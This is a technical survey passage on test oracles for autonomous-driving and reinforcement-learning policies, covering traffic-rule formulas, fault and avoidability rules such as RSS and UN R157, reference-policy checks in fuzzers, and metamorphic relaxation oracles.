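California's speed laws also leave some limits unspecified. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, check Autoware against 11 state traffic regulations in scenarios that a language model helped them reconstruct from crash reports. For speed, they draw on two sections of the California Vehicle Code. Section 22349 gives maximum speeds in miles per hour, which a program can check directly. Section 22350 forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent", so someone has to choose a number for every combination of traffic, weather and road.

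Safa and colleagues compared their oracle with two human assessors on six scenarios. The oracle counted 13 violations, the first assessor 13 and the second 11. These totals are close, but the oracle and the assessors may not have identified the same violations. All six scenarios came from real crashes and each contained at least one violation, so the comparison provides little evidence about false alarms on good driving.

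### Violations that are not faults

Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence on false alarms because they manually reviewed the runs that violated their formula. They tested Apollo in eight kinds of road situation, running five searches of 520 tests for each. Of the 20,800 runs, 4,043 violated the formula, and they confirmed 2,666 of those as failures by Apollo. The other 1,377, about a third, had other causes, such as another vehicle occupying the destination or a crash between cars outside Apollo's control that blocked the junction.

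The proportion of violations that reviewers attributed to Apollo depended heavily on the situation, from all 290 at junctions of two-way roads to only 72 of 241 at junctions with stop signs. A formula that requires the car to arrive will produce false alarms wherever something else can prevent it from arriving, so false alarms depend on the road and the traffic as much as on the wording of the rule.

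The reviewers sorted the failures into 19 kinds, such as braking too softly in emergencies and getting stuck between two lanes while overtaking. Random testing with the same number of runs found 13 of the 19. Two of the kinds did not violate the formula, but the researchers noticed them while watching the runs. In one, Apollo followed a vehicle moving at less than 0.5 metres per second and never overtook it. This behaviour satisfies the formula as long as the car arrives before the simulation ends, so the oracle also missed faults, though Zhou and colleagues don't estimate how many.

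Larger sets of formulas can make such errors harder to see. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a later version of Apollo against 81 formulas from Chinese law. A language model rates violations of each law from 0 to 4 for severity and from 0 to 4 for frequency, and the law's weight is the product of the two ratings divided by 4. *ROMAN* then uses the weighted robustness values to train a neural network to generate scenarios in which Apollo is likely to break important laws. The weights affect only the search, and any negative robustness value still counts as a violation.

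ROMAN produced violations of all 81 formulas. At junctions of two-way roads, it averaged 6.41 violations per scenario, compared with 4.11 for LawBreaker. Chi and colleagues had a police officer and four engineers review the weights, but the violation counts come directly from the formulas. One law that only ROMAN violated allows vehicles past the stop line to proceed on yellow. A permission can't be violated, so at least some of these violations exist only because of how the laws were translated into formulas. Chi and colleagues also selected laws that were easy to express in temporal logic, so violating all 81 formulas doesn't amount to covering the traffic code.

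Their results do show that finding no violations can be weak evidence that a system obeys a law. Sun and colleagues had found no violations of Article 52, on giving way at junctions without lights, or Article 53, on entering congested junctions, but ROMAN found violations of both. The newer version of Apollo may drive differently, but the earlier tests may also never have created the situations in which those laws apply.

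### Rules that never trigger

Most traffic rules have the form "if this situation arises, do that". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. The rule "if the ego vehicle overtakes, it keeps one metre from the other vehicle" is therefore true of every run in which the ego vehicle never overtakes, even one in which it waits behind a truck for an hour.

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, tested two driving agents in CARLA against nine rules: eight based on Virginia's driving laws, plus a relaxed version of one of them. When they placed vehicles at random, 80 simulations triggered only two of the nine rules. An ordinary pass/fail report would have shown no violations of the other seven, even though the simulations never tested them.

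STADA generates scenarios from the trigger. It first lists the ways the trigger could occur, each as a graph with vehicles as points and relations such as "behind" or "to the right of" as links. It removes duplicate and self-contradictory graphs. For each remaining graph, it builds a starting scene and plans routes that should produce the trigger. During the simulation, it speeds up other vehicles that fall behind the ego vehicle and slows down those that get ahead, because most traffic rules apply only when vehicles are close together.

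The nine rules could be triggered in 15 physically possible ways. STADA reached 12 of them (80%) in 80 simulations. The best alternative, random placement with ten times as many vehicles, reached five (33%), which STADA passed after 10 to 12 simulations. These figures measure how thoroughly the tests set up the situations that the rules cover, not how many faults the tests found. A system that drives perfectly could have the same coverage as one that breaks every rule.

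Every method failed to trigger two of the rules. One applied when two vehicles reached a junction in the same simulation frame, which lasts a twentieth of a second. Saha and colleagues relaxed it by replacing "in the next frame" with "eventually", and STADA then triggered it with both agents. The other rule concerned overtaking through the opposing lane. STADA planned routes that required this, but both agents stayed behind the vehicle in front. Better scenario generation can't solve this problem, because the rule is triggered only if the system under test overtakes.

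The way robustness is calculated can have the same effect as a missing trigger. AVUnit gives the condition "a equals b" a value of −|a − b|, which is 0 when they are equal and negative otherwise. One example rule from Zhou and colleagues begins "if the colour of the light equals red". An if-then rule's score is the larger of the trigger's value with its sign reversed and the value of the rule's second part. This trigger's value is never above zero, so the rule's score is never below zero. AVUnit records a violation only when the score is below zero, so under these definitions a car could drive through every red light and pass. The experiments on Apollo used only the collision and destination rules, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

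A test may trigger a rule yet reveal little about whether the car follows it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it get through without adjusting its driving. The car passes, but so would one that ignores traffic lights. Counting how often each rule triggered would reveal rules that no run tested, but not tests as easy as this one.

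### Runs that end too soon

Suppose the simulation ends when the ego vehicle has waited behind the truck for 40 seconds. The car has neither kept nor broken the rule that it must move within 60 seconds, because it still has 20 seconds left. Many tools give a verdict anyway. AVUnit treats "eventually" as "before the run ends", so it fails a car that is driving sensibly towards its destination when time runs out. DriveFuzz's immobility timer makes the opposite error and passes a stationary car whenever the run is shorter than the limit.

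A third verdict, *undecided*, would avoid both errors. In the stricter form of this idea, an oracle reports a violation only if every possible continuation of the run would break the rule, a pass only if every possible continuation would satisfy it, and undecided otherwise. If the rule is "always at most 60 km/h", one reading of 61 km/h is enough to report a violation, since nothing later can undo it. The oracle can never report a pass on this rule from a finite run, because the car might speed up after the recording stops.

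Applying this literally would leave a tester with almost no passes. A more practical version treats "always" as "throughout this run" and reports "undecided" only when a time window is still open when the run ends. The tester can then extend the truck simulation by 20 seconds and get an answer. This works only for rules with a time window. "Eventually pass the truck" has none, so a car that has waited for an hour still hasn't broken it.

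### Priorities between rules

The stalled truck also puts two rules in conflict, because waiting holds up traffic and passing means crossing the solid line. If the two rules are joined by "and", every run gets a negative value. A fuzzer that searches for low values may even favor such scenarios, since every driving system fails them.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) proposes ranking rules by priority, a method developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a *rulebook* measures how badly an outcome violates it. Two rules may share a rank or have no ranking relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, it violates some higher-priority rule less badly.

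Three invented outcomes for the truck show how this works:

| Outcome | Collisions | Time traffic is held up | Time over the line | Drivers forced to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for an hour | 0 | 3,600 seconds | 0 seconds | 0 |
| Waits for a gap, then passes | 0 | 40 seconds | 6 seconds | 0 |
| Passes at once | 0 | 0 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 |

A ranking of traffic rules resolves conflicts only between the rules it includes. Suppose a stalled truck blocks a lane, and the rule against holding up traffic ranks above the rule against crossing the line. A driver who carefully crosses the line to pass the truck then scores better than one who waits behind it for an hour, and nobody has to write an exception for stalled trucks. But if no rule covers forcing others to brake, a reckless driver who passes sooner by making other cars brake scores better than both. Adding that rule and ranking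 it above delay puts the careful driver first.

Strict priority also rules out compromise. If the rule against delay ranks above the rule against crossing the line, saving a single second justifies any amount of time on the wrong side of the road, as long as no higher-ranked rule is violated more severely. A tester who finds that absurd could count only delays of more than a minute, but that brings back an invented threshold. If the two rules aren't ranked relative to each other, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the careful driver or the waiting car did better.

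No single ranking suits every situation either. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that uses rulebooks, sorts rules into groups such as safety, compliance with the road layout and passenger comfort. It offers its orderings only as baselines because priorities can change, for example when an emergency vehicle is nearby. It also provides an algorithm that swaps the ranks of groups until the ordering agrees as closely as it can with people's preferences between recorded trajectories. The result depends on which people are asked and which trajectories they see.

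A rulebook also ranks outcomes against each other but doesn't define which ones are acceptable. If the only trace shows a car crossing the line, an oracle can't use the ranking to determine whether a better outcome was possible. It needs a second outcome for comparison, one that the car could have achieved from the same starting point.

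## Deciding whether a failure was avoidable and who was at fault

A fuzzer that controls the other vehicles can cause a collision no matter how good the driving software is, so even many such collisions would reveal little about the software. The fuzzer can send a van through a red light into the ego vehicle's door, or box the ego vehicle in and hit it from behind. Zhong and colleagues describe one method that makes the vehicles closest to the ego vehicle rush at it for three seconds.

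*Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes ASF, a fuzzer for Apollo. Reckless drivers nearby can cause accidents that the ego vehicle can't avoid even when its software behaves correctly, so ASF keeps a crash only if a liability check puts the ego vehicle at fault. The check uses the objects involved, the point of contact and the movements before the crash, but the paper doesn't give the rule that combines them.

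Whether the ego vehicle was at fault and whether any driver could have avoided the crash are separate questions. If an oncoming car drifts slowly over the line, its driver is to blame, but an alert ego vehicle may still be able to avoid the crash by braking. An ego vehicle that speeds towards a stalled truck is at fault for hitting it, even though no driver could stop in the last few metres. Avoidability therefore depends on the point in the run from which the tester assesses it. In fuzzing, this is usually the start of the run, when the vehicle is in a state chosen by the fuzzer rather than the driving software.

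Testers have paid more attention to fault than to avoidability. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 32 papers in 2021 and list four on finding crashes for which the ego vehicle was at least partly responsible, and one on finding avoidable crashes. The tests for responsibility were simple. Depending on the tool, the other object had to be in front of the ego vehicle, within range of its sensors, or detected by them. One tool also required the ego vehicle to be moving. The detection requirement can wrongly absolve a car whose sensors miss a pedestrian in plain view.

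### Fault rules based on the moment of contact

More recent rules cover more situations. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, a benchmark for driving policies. Its fault rules follow those of nuPlan, an older benchmark, and use only the positions, speeds and directions of the two road users.

| Situation at contact | How the oracle recognises it | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
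|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle is stationary | Its speed is below 0.1 m/s | No |
| Other vehicle is stationary | Its speed is below 0.1 m/s | Yes |
| Ego vehicle drives into a vehicle ahead | The other vehicle is in a 60° cone in front, and the gap is closing faster than 0.5 m/s | Yes |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | The other vehicle is in a 30° sector at the rear | Only during a lane change |
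| Side contact | Any remaining case | Only during a lane change |
| Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Type of road user | Yes |

Distelzweig and colleagues count the ego vehicle as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes on the map and is drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres. They require both so that the oracle doesn't assign fault to a car for following a bend or a narrow road.

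These rules work well when the ego vehicle hits a stationary object. In one crash that Hu and colleagues found, vehicles were stopped ahead of Apollo and to its right. Apollo planned a path across a solid double yellow line and hit a traffic cone at about 11 km/h. It would be at fault under the rule for stationary objects, and the source code supports that verdict, since the planner never checked the type of line before borrowing the next lane.

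It's easy to construct cases that the rules get wrong, some of them on the road with the stalled truck:

- The ego vehicle pulls out to pass the truck, stops in the oncoming lane, and an oncoming car hits it. The ego vehicle was stationary, so the oracle clears it.
- The fuzzer starts the ego vehicle 10 metres behind the truck at 50 km/h. The truck was stationary, so the oracle blames the ego vehicle for a crash that no policy could avoid.
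- Another car swerves into the lane two metres ahead and brakes. By the time of contact it is a vehicle ahead with a closing gap, so the oracle blames the ego vehicle.
- The ego vehicle runs a red light and a crossing car hits its side. It wasn't changing lanes, so the oracle clears it.

BehaviorBench doesn't yet simulate traffic lights, so the last case can't arise there, but it would in any fuzzer that applied the same rules to city driving. The rule for pedestrians and cyclists has a different weakness, because BehaviorBench replays their recorded movements and they can't react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle takes a different path from the recorded driver, a cyclist may ride into its side, and the oracle will assign fault to the ego vehicle.

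Most of these errors come from judging the instant of contact instead of the seconds before it, which determine who had the right of way and who created the danger.

Such errors may also affect comparisons between policies. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a driving policy among copies of itself, then tested it in several kinds of traffic. Its at-fault collision rate was lowest among copies of itself and highest among vehicles that replayed recordings. They conclude that the policy had overfitted to its training partners. But a replayed car never brakes for the ego vehicle, and a real driver often would, so the oracle may be blaming the wrong party for some of those collisions. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the collision rate alone.

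### A minimum safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, looks at the seconds before contact. Zhong and colleagues describe it as a formal model for verifying that a planning algorithm can't cause an accident for which the ego vehicle is responsible. For one car following another, it defines a minimum safe distance:

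d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max.

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car accelerates at a, the most it is allowed, during the reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b_min, the gentlest braking that counts as a proper response. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

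When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder within the reaction time. If it doesn't and a crash follows, the rear car is to blame. A driver who cuts in too close creates the danger, and the car behind only has to brake as required. RSS can therefore clear a car that the contact rules would blame for hitting a vehicle ahead.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Let a be 2 m/s², b_min 4 m/s² and b_max 8 m/s². With a reaction time of half a second, the four terms are

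10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 14.1 = 51.3 metres.

With a reaction time of one second, they are

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 14.1 = 67.4 metres.

If the actual gap is 60 metres, the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance under the first setting and breaks the rule under the second. Nothing about its driving has changed. The other parameters matter just as much:

| Reaction time | Braking of the rear car (b_min) | Minimum distance | Verdict at 60 metres |
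|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 4 m/s² | 51.3 metres | Pass |
| 1 second | 4 m/s² | 67.4 metres | Violation |
| 1 second | 6 m/s² | 47.3 metres | Pass |

RSS supplies the formula but not these four values, so a tester who writes "keep a safe distance" as an RSS rule has to choose four numbers instead of one. This is still an improvement, because each number has a physical meaning, and a tester can defend a reaction time more easily than a bare distance. But when a fuzzer reports a violation at 60 metres, it may be only because of the reaction time ρ that the tester chose.

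RSS also does not determine whether a crash was avoidable. Under its rules, the ego vehicle is not at fault in the case of the slowly drifting oncoming car, even if braking would have prevented the crash.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have tried to define avoidability by comparing the system with a human driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. Such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If a simulated competent and careful human driver avoids a crash in the same situation, the crash counts as preventable and the system has to avoid it too.

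The regulation applies this to three situations. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, perhaps revealing a stalled truck. In the third, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. The regulation offers two driver models as guidance, and the simpler one can be worked by hand. In a cut-in it goes through these steps:

1. The driver notices the other car when its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
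2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. If the time to collision is then below two seconds, braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, about 7.6 m/s².

The model driver never steers. Suppose the system travels at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 40 km/h, so the gap closes at about 5.6 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes, and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids the crash if the gap was more than about 10 metres when the other car started to drift, ignoring the time that car needs to move across. A crash from a gap of 12 metres is therefore preventable and counts against the system, while one from 8 metres is classed as unpreventable.

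"Unpreventable" here means only that the driver model would have crashed. Software that started braking 0.2 seconds after the same cue would need less than 5 metres, so a crash from 8 metres is still avoidable under the definition for policies, which compares a policy with the best possible one. Under the United Nations text, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards, and a separate requirement is that they avoid any collision they safely can. An oracle built on the driver model alone checks only the weaker requirement that the system avoid collisions the model would have avoided.

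The model may not even match ordinary drivers. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both of the regulation's models on 38 real cut-ins from the United States. In each one, the human driver had braked and avoided a crash. They reconstructed the events from video and replaced the driver's braking with each model's. The simpler model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The other model, which brakes in proportion to the threat, generally braked much earlier than the human drivers and may overreact to small sideways movements.

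With the simpler model as the oracle, a system would have been excused for three crashes that real drivers avoided. Those are 8% of the sample, but the figure doesn't estimate the model's general error rate, because Olleja and colleagues used only events in which the driver avoided a crash. The model could therefore match the drivers but not outperform them. The sample also left out drivers who steered out of danger. The result does show that a regulation can specify values to hundredths of a second and still misplace the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes.

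Real drivers also vary, so one attentive person may be able to avoid a collision after a cut-in when another could not. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) therefore estimates the probability that a skilled and attentive driver avoids the collision, and looks for the speeds and distances at which this probability exceeds a threshold. Similarly, it treats a situation as foreseeable if it is likely enough to occur in real traffic. This could help with fuzzing, since a test in which several cars ram the ego vehicle at once would not count as foreseeable. Someone still has to set both thresholds. The numbers that testers use to describe a scenario also affect the outcome, and *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that how much they matter depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the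 test criteria.

Newer rules are less specific about the driver. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver only as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore classify the same crash differently while both following the guidance.

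### Running a second policy on the same test

A driver model is a simple policy, limited to braking in a few kinds of situation. For other tests, and for controllers that don't drive cars, a tester can use a fully trained second policy instead. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) did this to compare fuzzers fairly, because some might otherwise score well by generating impossible tests. A test in CARLA consists of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and it is impractical to check directly whether the ego vehicle could succeed under each combination.

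Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a separately trained reference policy succeeds on the same test. This resembles Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, except that they compare only outcomes, so the two policies can drive quite differently without triggering a report.

They tested one policy in each of three environments. For each environment, the reference policy was the one that failed least often on random tests.

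| Environment | What counts as a failure | Failure rate of the tested policy | Failure rate of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | The car doesn't get out of the valley within 200 steps | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | The two-legged robot falls within 300 steps | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | The car collides, or doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps | 7.2% | 2.5% |

The rates for the tested policies come from 1,000 random tests each. Kang and colleagues chose policies that rarely fail, because a policy that fails everywhere would make all fuzzers look equally good.

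Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers and random testing. They ran each method for up to 12 hours in each environment and repeated every experiment five times. The best-known of the fuzzers is MDPFuzz, which mutates starting states. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original version keeps a mutated start for further use only if the run goes through a sequence of states that looks unlikely given the earlier runs. A later replication showed that simpler rules often found more crashes than this guidance did, so Kang and colleagues used an updated version.

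The table gives the average number of unique crashes that passed the reference check.

| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | Mutates promising starting states | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | Draws every test at random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | Searches for failures with different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
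| G-Model | Generates unusual tests with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | Favours situations that a neural network finds hard to predict | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs early if they resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz came first in all three environments, and random testing beat most of the purpose-built fuzzers. Speed explains much of this ranking. On BipedalWalker, random testing completed about 445,000 tests and SeqDivFuzz about 7,400. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz also ran out of starting states within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in every repeat, the same as the number of starting states it was given.

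MDPFuzz clearly outperforms random testing only on BipedalWalker. On MountainCar the two differ by about 2%, which is no more than the variation between repeats. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes on average, but the standard deviation of its results was 55% of the mean.

"Unique" is also a weak condition, because two crashes count as different if their starting states or paths differ at all. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by how the car behaved, those from MDPFuzz fell into two groups on average, and those from random testing into about six. A developer might therefore learn more from the 157 crashes found by random testing than from the 291 found by MDPFuzz.

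The methods rank differently again when judged by how useful their crashes are for retraining. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes from each method, then ran all six methods again. Only the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, made the policy harder for every other method to crash, by between 2% and 80%. After the policy was retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. All the crashes used for retraining had passed the reference check, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a crash is useful for repair.

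### What the reference policy can and cannot prove

Kang and colleagues attribute a crash to the tested policy when a reference policy succeeds on the same run. This reasoning is sound in one direction, because the reference policy's success shows that success was possible on that run, however difficult the test was.

If the reference policy fails too, the tester still does not know whether the test could be passed. Every policy might have crashed, or the two policies might share a fault. The check discards the test in both cases, which removes many potential false alarms but also misses faults.

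The failure rates limit how many faults the check can miss on random tests. In 1,000 random CARLA tests, the tested policy fails about 72 times and the reference about 25 times. The check discards a failure only if both policies fail, so it discards at most 25 of the 72, or about a third. If the two policies failed independently, they would fail together about twice. The true number is probably higher, because a difficult junction is difficult for both. The reference never failed in random testing on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, so the check would have discarded almost nothing there.

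Fuzzers, however, search for difficult tests, and a reference that fails on 2.5% of ordinary tests may fail on far more of these. Kang and colleagues report only the crashes that passed the check. Counting the discarded crashes would be useful, because a high number would mean either that the fuzzer generates many impossible tests or that the reference is too weak to serve as a check.

Training a second policy separately doesn't guarantee that it has different weaknesses. The self-taught policies that Distelzweig and colleagues trained almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves. Among vehicles controlled by a simple car-following formula, their at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high, and further training didn't steadily reduce it. Two policies that both trained only among copies of themselves could easily share this weakness. If one served as the reference for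 the other, the check would miss the weakness, because both would crash in the worst situations and the check would discard those crashes as unavoidable. A reference with a different design, such as a planner built from hand-written rules, is less likely to fail in the same situations, even if it drives worse overall.

Even when the reference succeeds, it has only avoided the failure condition, which may not cover unsafe driving. Suppose the tested policy waits behind the stalled truck for a safe gap in the traffic and runs out of time, while the reference pulls out at once, forces an oncoming driver to brake hard, and arrives. The CARLA experiment counts missing the destination as a failure but not forcing another driver to brake. The check would therefore report a valid failure by the tested policy because the reference arrived, even though it drove recklessly.

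The check also doesn't establish who was at fault. Suppose a van runs a red light and the reference policy happens to accelerate out of its path. If the tested policy gets hit, the crash counts as avoidable, even though a court would blame the van's driver. Whether a developer should spend time on the crash depends on how much better than a lawful driver the system is supposed to be, which can't be determined by running a second policy.

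### Luck

Everything so far assumes that both policies face the same run. If the simulator makes random choices, the reference policy may succeed by luck.

In the earlier example with a random road surface, a policy that brakes at once crashes only on the wet road, with probability 0.3, and no policy can do better. If the reference is a copy of that policy and the simulator chooses the road surface separately for each run, the policy crashes while its copy stops in time in 21% of tests (0.3 × 0.7). In those tests, the oracle reports a fault even though the policy has none.

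The policy that brakes 0.3 seconds late crashes half the time, and the oracle reports it in 35% of tests against the same reference. A single pair of runs therefore provides little evidence for telling the faulty policy from the perfect one. A fuzzer that runs thousands of tests will produce many reports against both.

Using the same random seed for both runs solves the problem in this example because both policies get the same road. If the road is wet, both crash and the check discards the test. If it is damp, the late braker crashes while the reference stops, which is the right result. Mazouni and colleagues go further and fix all the randomness in the simulator, so every test produces one trajectory and one verdict. This makes the results repeatable, but each verdict applies only to one set of random events, as with the seed-bugs that Eniser and colleagues define.

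Two policies run with the same seed can also stop facing the same test partway through. Suppose the simulator draws a random number each time a pedestrian comes near the ego vehicle, to decide whether the pedestrian steps out. If one policy drives faster and meets the pedestrians in a different order, the two runs use the same numbers for different pedestrians. The studies of repeatability also found that in CARLA, even two runs with identical starting conditions can turn out differently.

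The remaining option is to run both policies many times from the same state and compare how often they fail. Eniser and colleagues used 50 runs to estimate a failure rate, but 50 runs of each policy are barely enough to tell a rate of 30% from one of 50%. Repeated runs are also slow. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, random testing in CARLA took about 18 seconds per test. At that pace, repeating the 291 crashes from MDPFuzz 50 times with each policy would take about six days, compared with the 12 hours it took to find them. A tester could start with a few repeats and do all 50 only for crashes where the two policies still seem to differ.

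Adding more reference policies would reduce the number of shared faults that the check discards, because one success among them is enough to count a failure as avoidable. It would also make a lucky success more likely, so the tester would have to repeat the successful runs as well. Crashes that every reference shares would stay undecided. To settle some of them, the tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on another driver's skill, such as the tested policy's own success from a state that is at least as hard.

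## Comparing a policy with itself on easier and harder states

Suppose a program that computes factorials returns 3,628,800 for 10. A tester who doesn't know whether that is right can run the program on 11 and check that the second answer is 11 times the first. If it isn't, at least one of the answers is wrong. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, use the factorial to explain *metamorphic relations*, which specify how a program's outputs must relate when its inputs relate in a known way. Gross and colleagues write such a relation as

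r_i(x, y) → r_o(P(x), P(y)),

where P is the program, x and y are two inputs, r_i is the relation between the inputs and r_o is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. Breaking the relation proves that the program is faulty, but satisfying it doesn't prove that the program is correct. A broken program that returns 0 for every number passes the factorial check, because 0 is 11 times 0.

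Eniser and colleagues compare a policy's outcomes in harder and easier versions of the same situation. If the policy copes with the harder version but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. For a driving policy, it would be more obvious to compare actions, such as by checking that the car slows down by a quarter when it rains, but then someone has to know the right response to rain.

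Suppose an oncoming car fills the other lane on the road with the stalled truck, and the policy brakes in time. The tester deletes the oncoming car and reruns the test. Now the policy tries to pass and crashes into the corner of the truck. Braking would have worked here too, so the crash was avoidable. The tester knows this from the policy's success in the first run and doesn't need a reference policy.

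### Relaxations

The argument depends on how Eniser and colleagues define an easier state. They say that a state t *relaxes* a state s if, for every policy run from s, there is a policy that does at least as well from t. This means that whenever the first policy succeeds from s under some random seed, the second succeeds from t under the same seed. A state that is exactly as hard as s therefore also relaxes it.

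Now suppose that t relaxes s, and that the tested policy π fails more often from t than from s. Then t is a bug in π, as three steps show:

1. Some policy achieves the lowest possible failure probability from s. Because t relaxes s, some policy fails no more often than that from t, so P∗φ(t) ≤ P∗φ(s).
2. The tested policy can't beat the minimum, so P∗φ(s) ≤ Pφ(π,s).
3. By assumption, Pφ(π,s) < Pφ(π,t). Together these give P∗φ(t) < Pφ(π,t), which is the definition of a bug.

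The minimum P∗φ is hard to compute, but it appears only in the proof. The tester needs to estimate only two failure rates, both for the policy under test.

A similar argument covers seed-bugs, which are failed runs that some other policy would have survived under the same random seed. If π succeeds from s but fails from t under the same seed, the definition of a relaxation guarantees that some policy succeeds from t under that seed, so the failed run is a seed-bug. This check needs only two runs, and it suits test suites like that of Betten and colleagues, who define a test case as a state and the key that determines the simulator's random choices.

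If the simulator makes no random choices, bugs and seed-bugs coincide, and any state from which success is possible relaxes every other state, however different the two look. To show that t relaxes s, the tester only needs to know that t is solvable if s is.

### One test in the Highway game

Eniser and colleagues built these checks into a tool called π-fuzz and tried it on Highway, a simplified driving game they wrote. The road has two lanes, with fast cars on the left and slow ones on the right. The other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, but they may enter or leave the road at random. The policy can speed up, slow down, switch to the left or right lane, or do nothing, and it has to reach the end without crashing.

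The other cars don't react to what happens around them, so deleting one doesn't change how the rest move. Any sequence of driving decisions that avoids a crash when the extra car is present also avoids a crash when it is absent, so deleting a car ahead of the ego vehicle is a relaxation.

A test for seed-bugs proceeds as follows:

1. The fuzzer picks a state from its pool, or sometimes a fresh starting state, and takes up to three further actions. Most are random, but some follow the policy's own preferences. If the resulting state is far enough from every state in the pool, the fuzzer adds it.
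2. Once the pool is complete, the oracle takes a state t from it, fixes a random seed and runs the policy. If the policy reaches the end of the road, this version of the oracle has nothing to report.
3. If the policy crashes, the oracle adds one car at a safe distance to make a harder state s, and runs the policy from there under the same seed.
4. If the policy survives, the oracle reports the crash from t as a seed-bug. Otherwise it goes back to t and adds a different car, up to 500 times.

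Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane behind a slow car, with a fast car coming up on the left. The policy switches lanes and the fast car hits it. The oracle then adds another car some way ahead in the left lane. This time the policy slows down, stays in the right lane, and reaches the end. Slowing down would also have worked without the added car, so the oracle reports the crash.

An extended version of the oracle also uses the tests that the policy passes. It deletes cars from them and reports every easier state in which the policy crashes. A third version looks for bugs in the full sense. It runs the policy 50 times from t and 50 times from each harder state, and reports t if the policy fails less often from any harder state than from t.

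### Results in three games

Eniser and colleagues ran π-fuzz for 24 hours on each of three games and repeated every experiment eight times. In LunarLander, they made a state easier by lowering the ground, which gives the craft more time to land. In BipedalWalker, they smoothed the ground the robot has to cross. The table compares the oracles with exact verdicts on Highway, the only game small enough to allow them.

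| Oracle | What it reports | Average number in Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Bugs | 588.7 |
| Relaxation oracle, 50 runs per state | Bugs | 553.2 |
| Exact calculation | Seed-bugs | 79.8 |
| Relaxation oracle, one run per state | Seed-bugs | 71.2 |
| Simple driving rule | Seed-bugs | 40.3 |

The relaxation oracles reported 94% as many bugs as the exact calculation and 89% as many seed-bugs. Under the driving rule, a decision that works in a harder state should not change in an easier one. This rule found about half of the seed-bugs, because a policy can make the same first decision in both states and fail later. It also raises false alarms, since a different decision may be just as good, but the figure of 40.3 excludes them.

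Bugs far outnumber seed-bugs because the seed-bug oracles test only one seed per state. A policy may succeed in that one run and still fail more often than it should over many runs.

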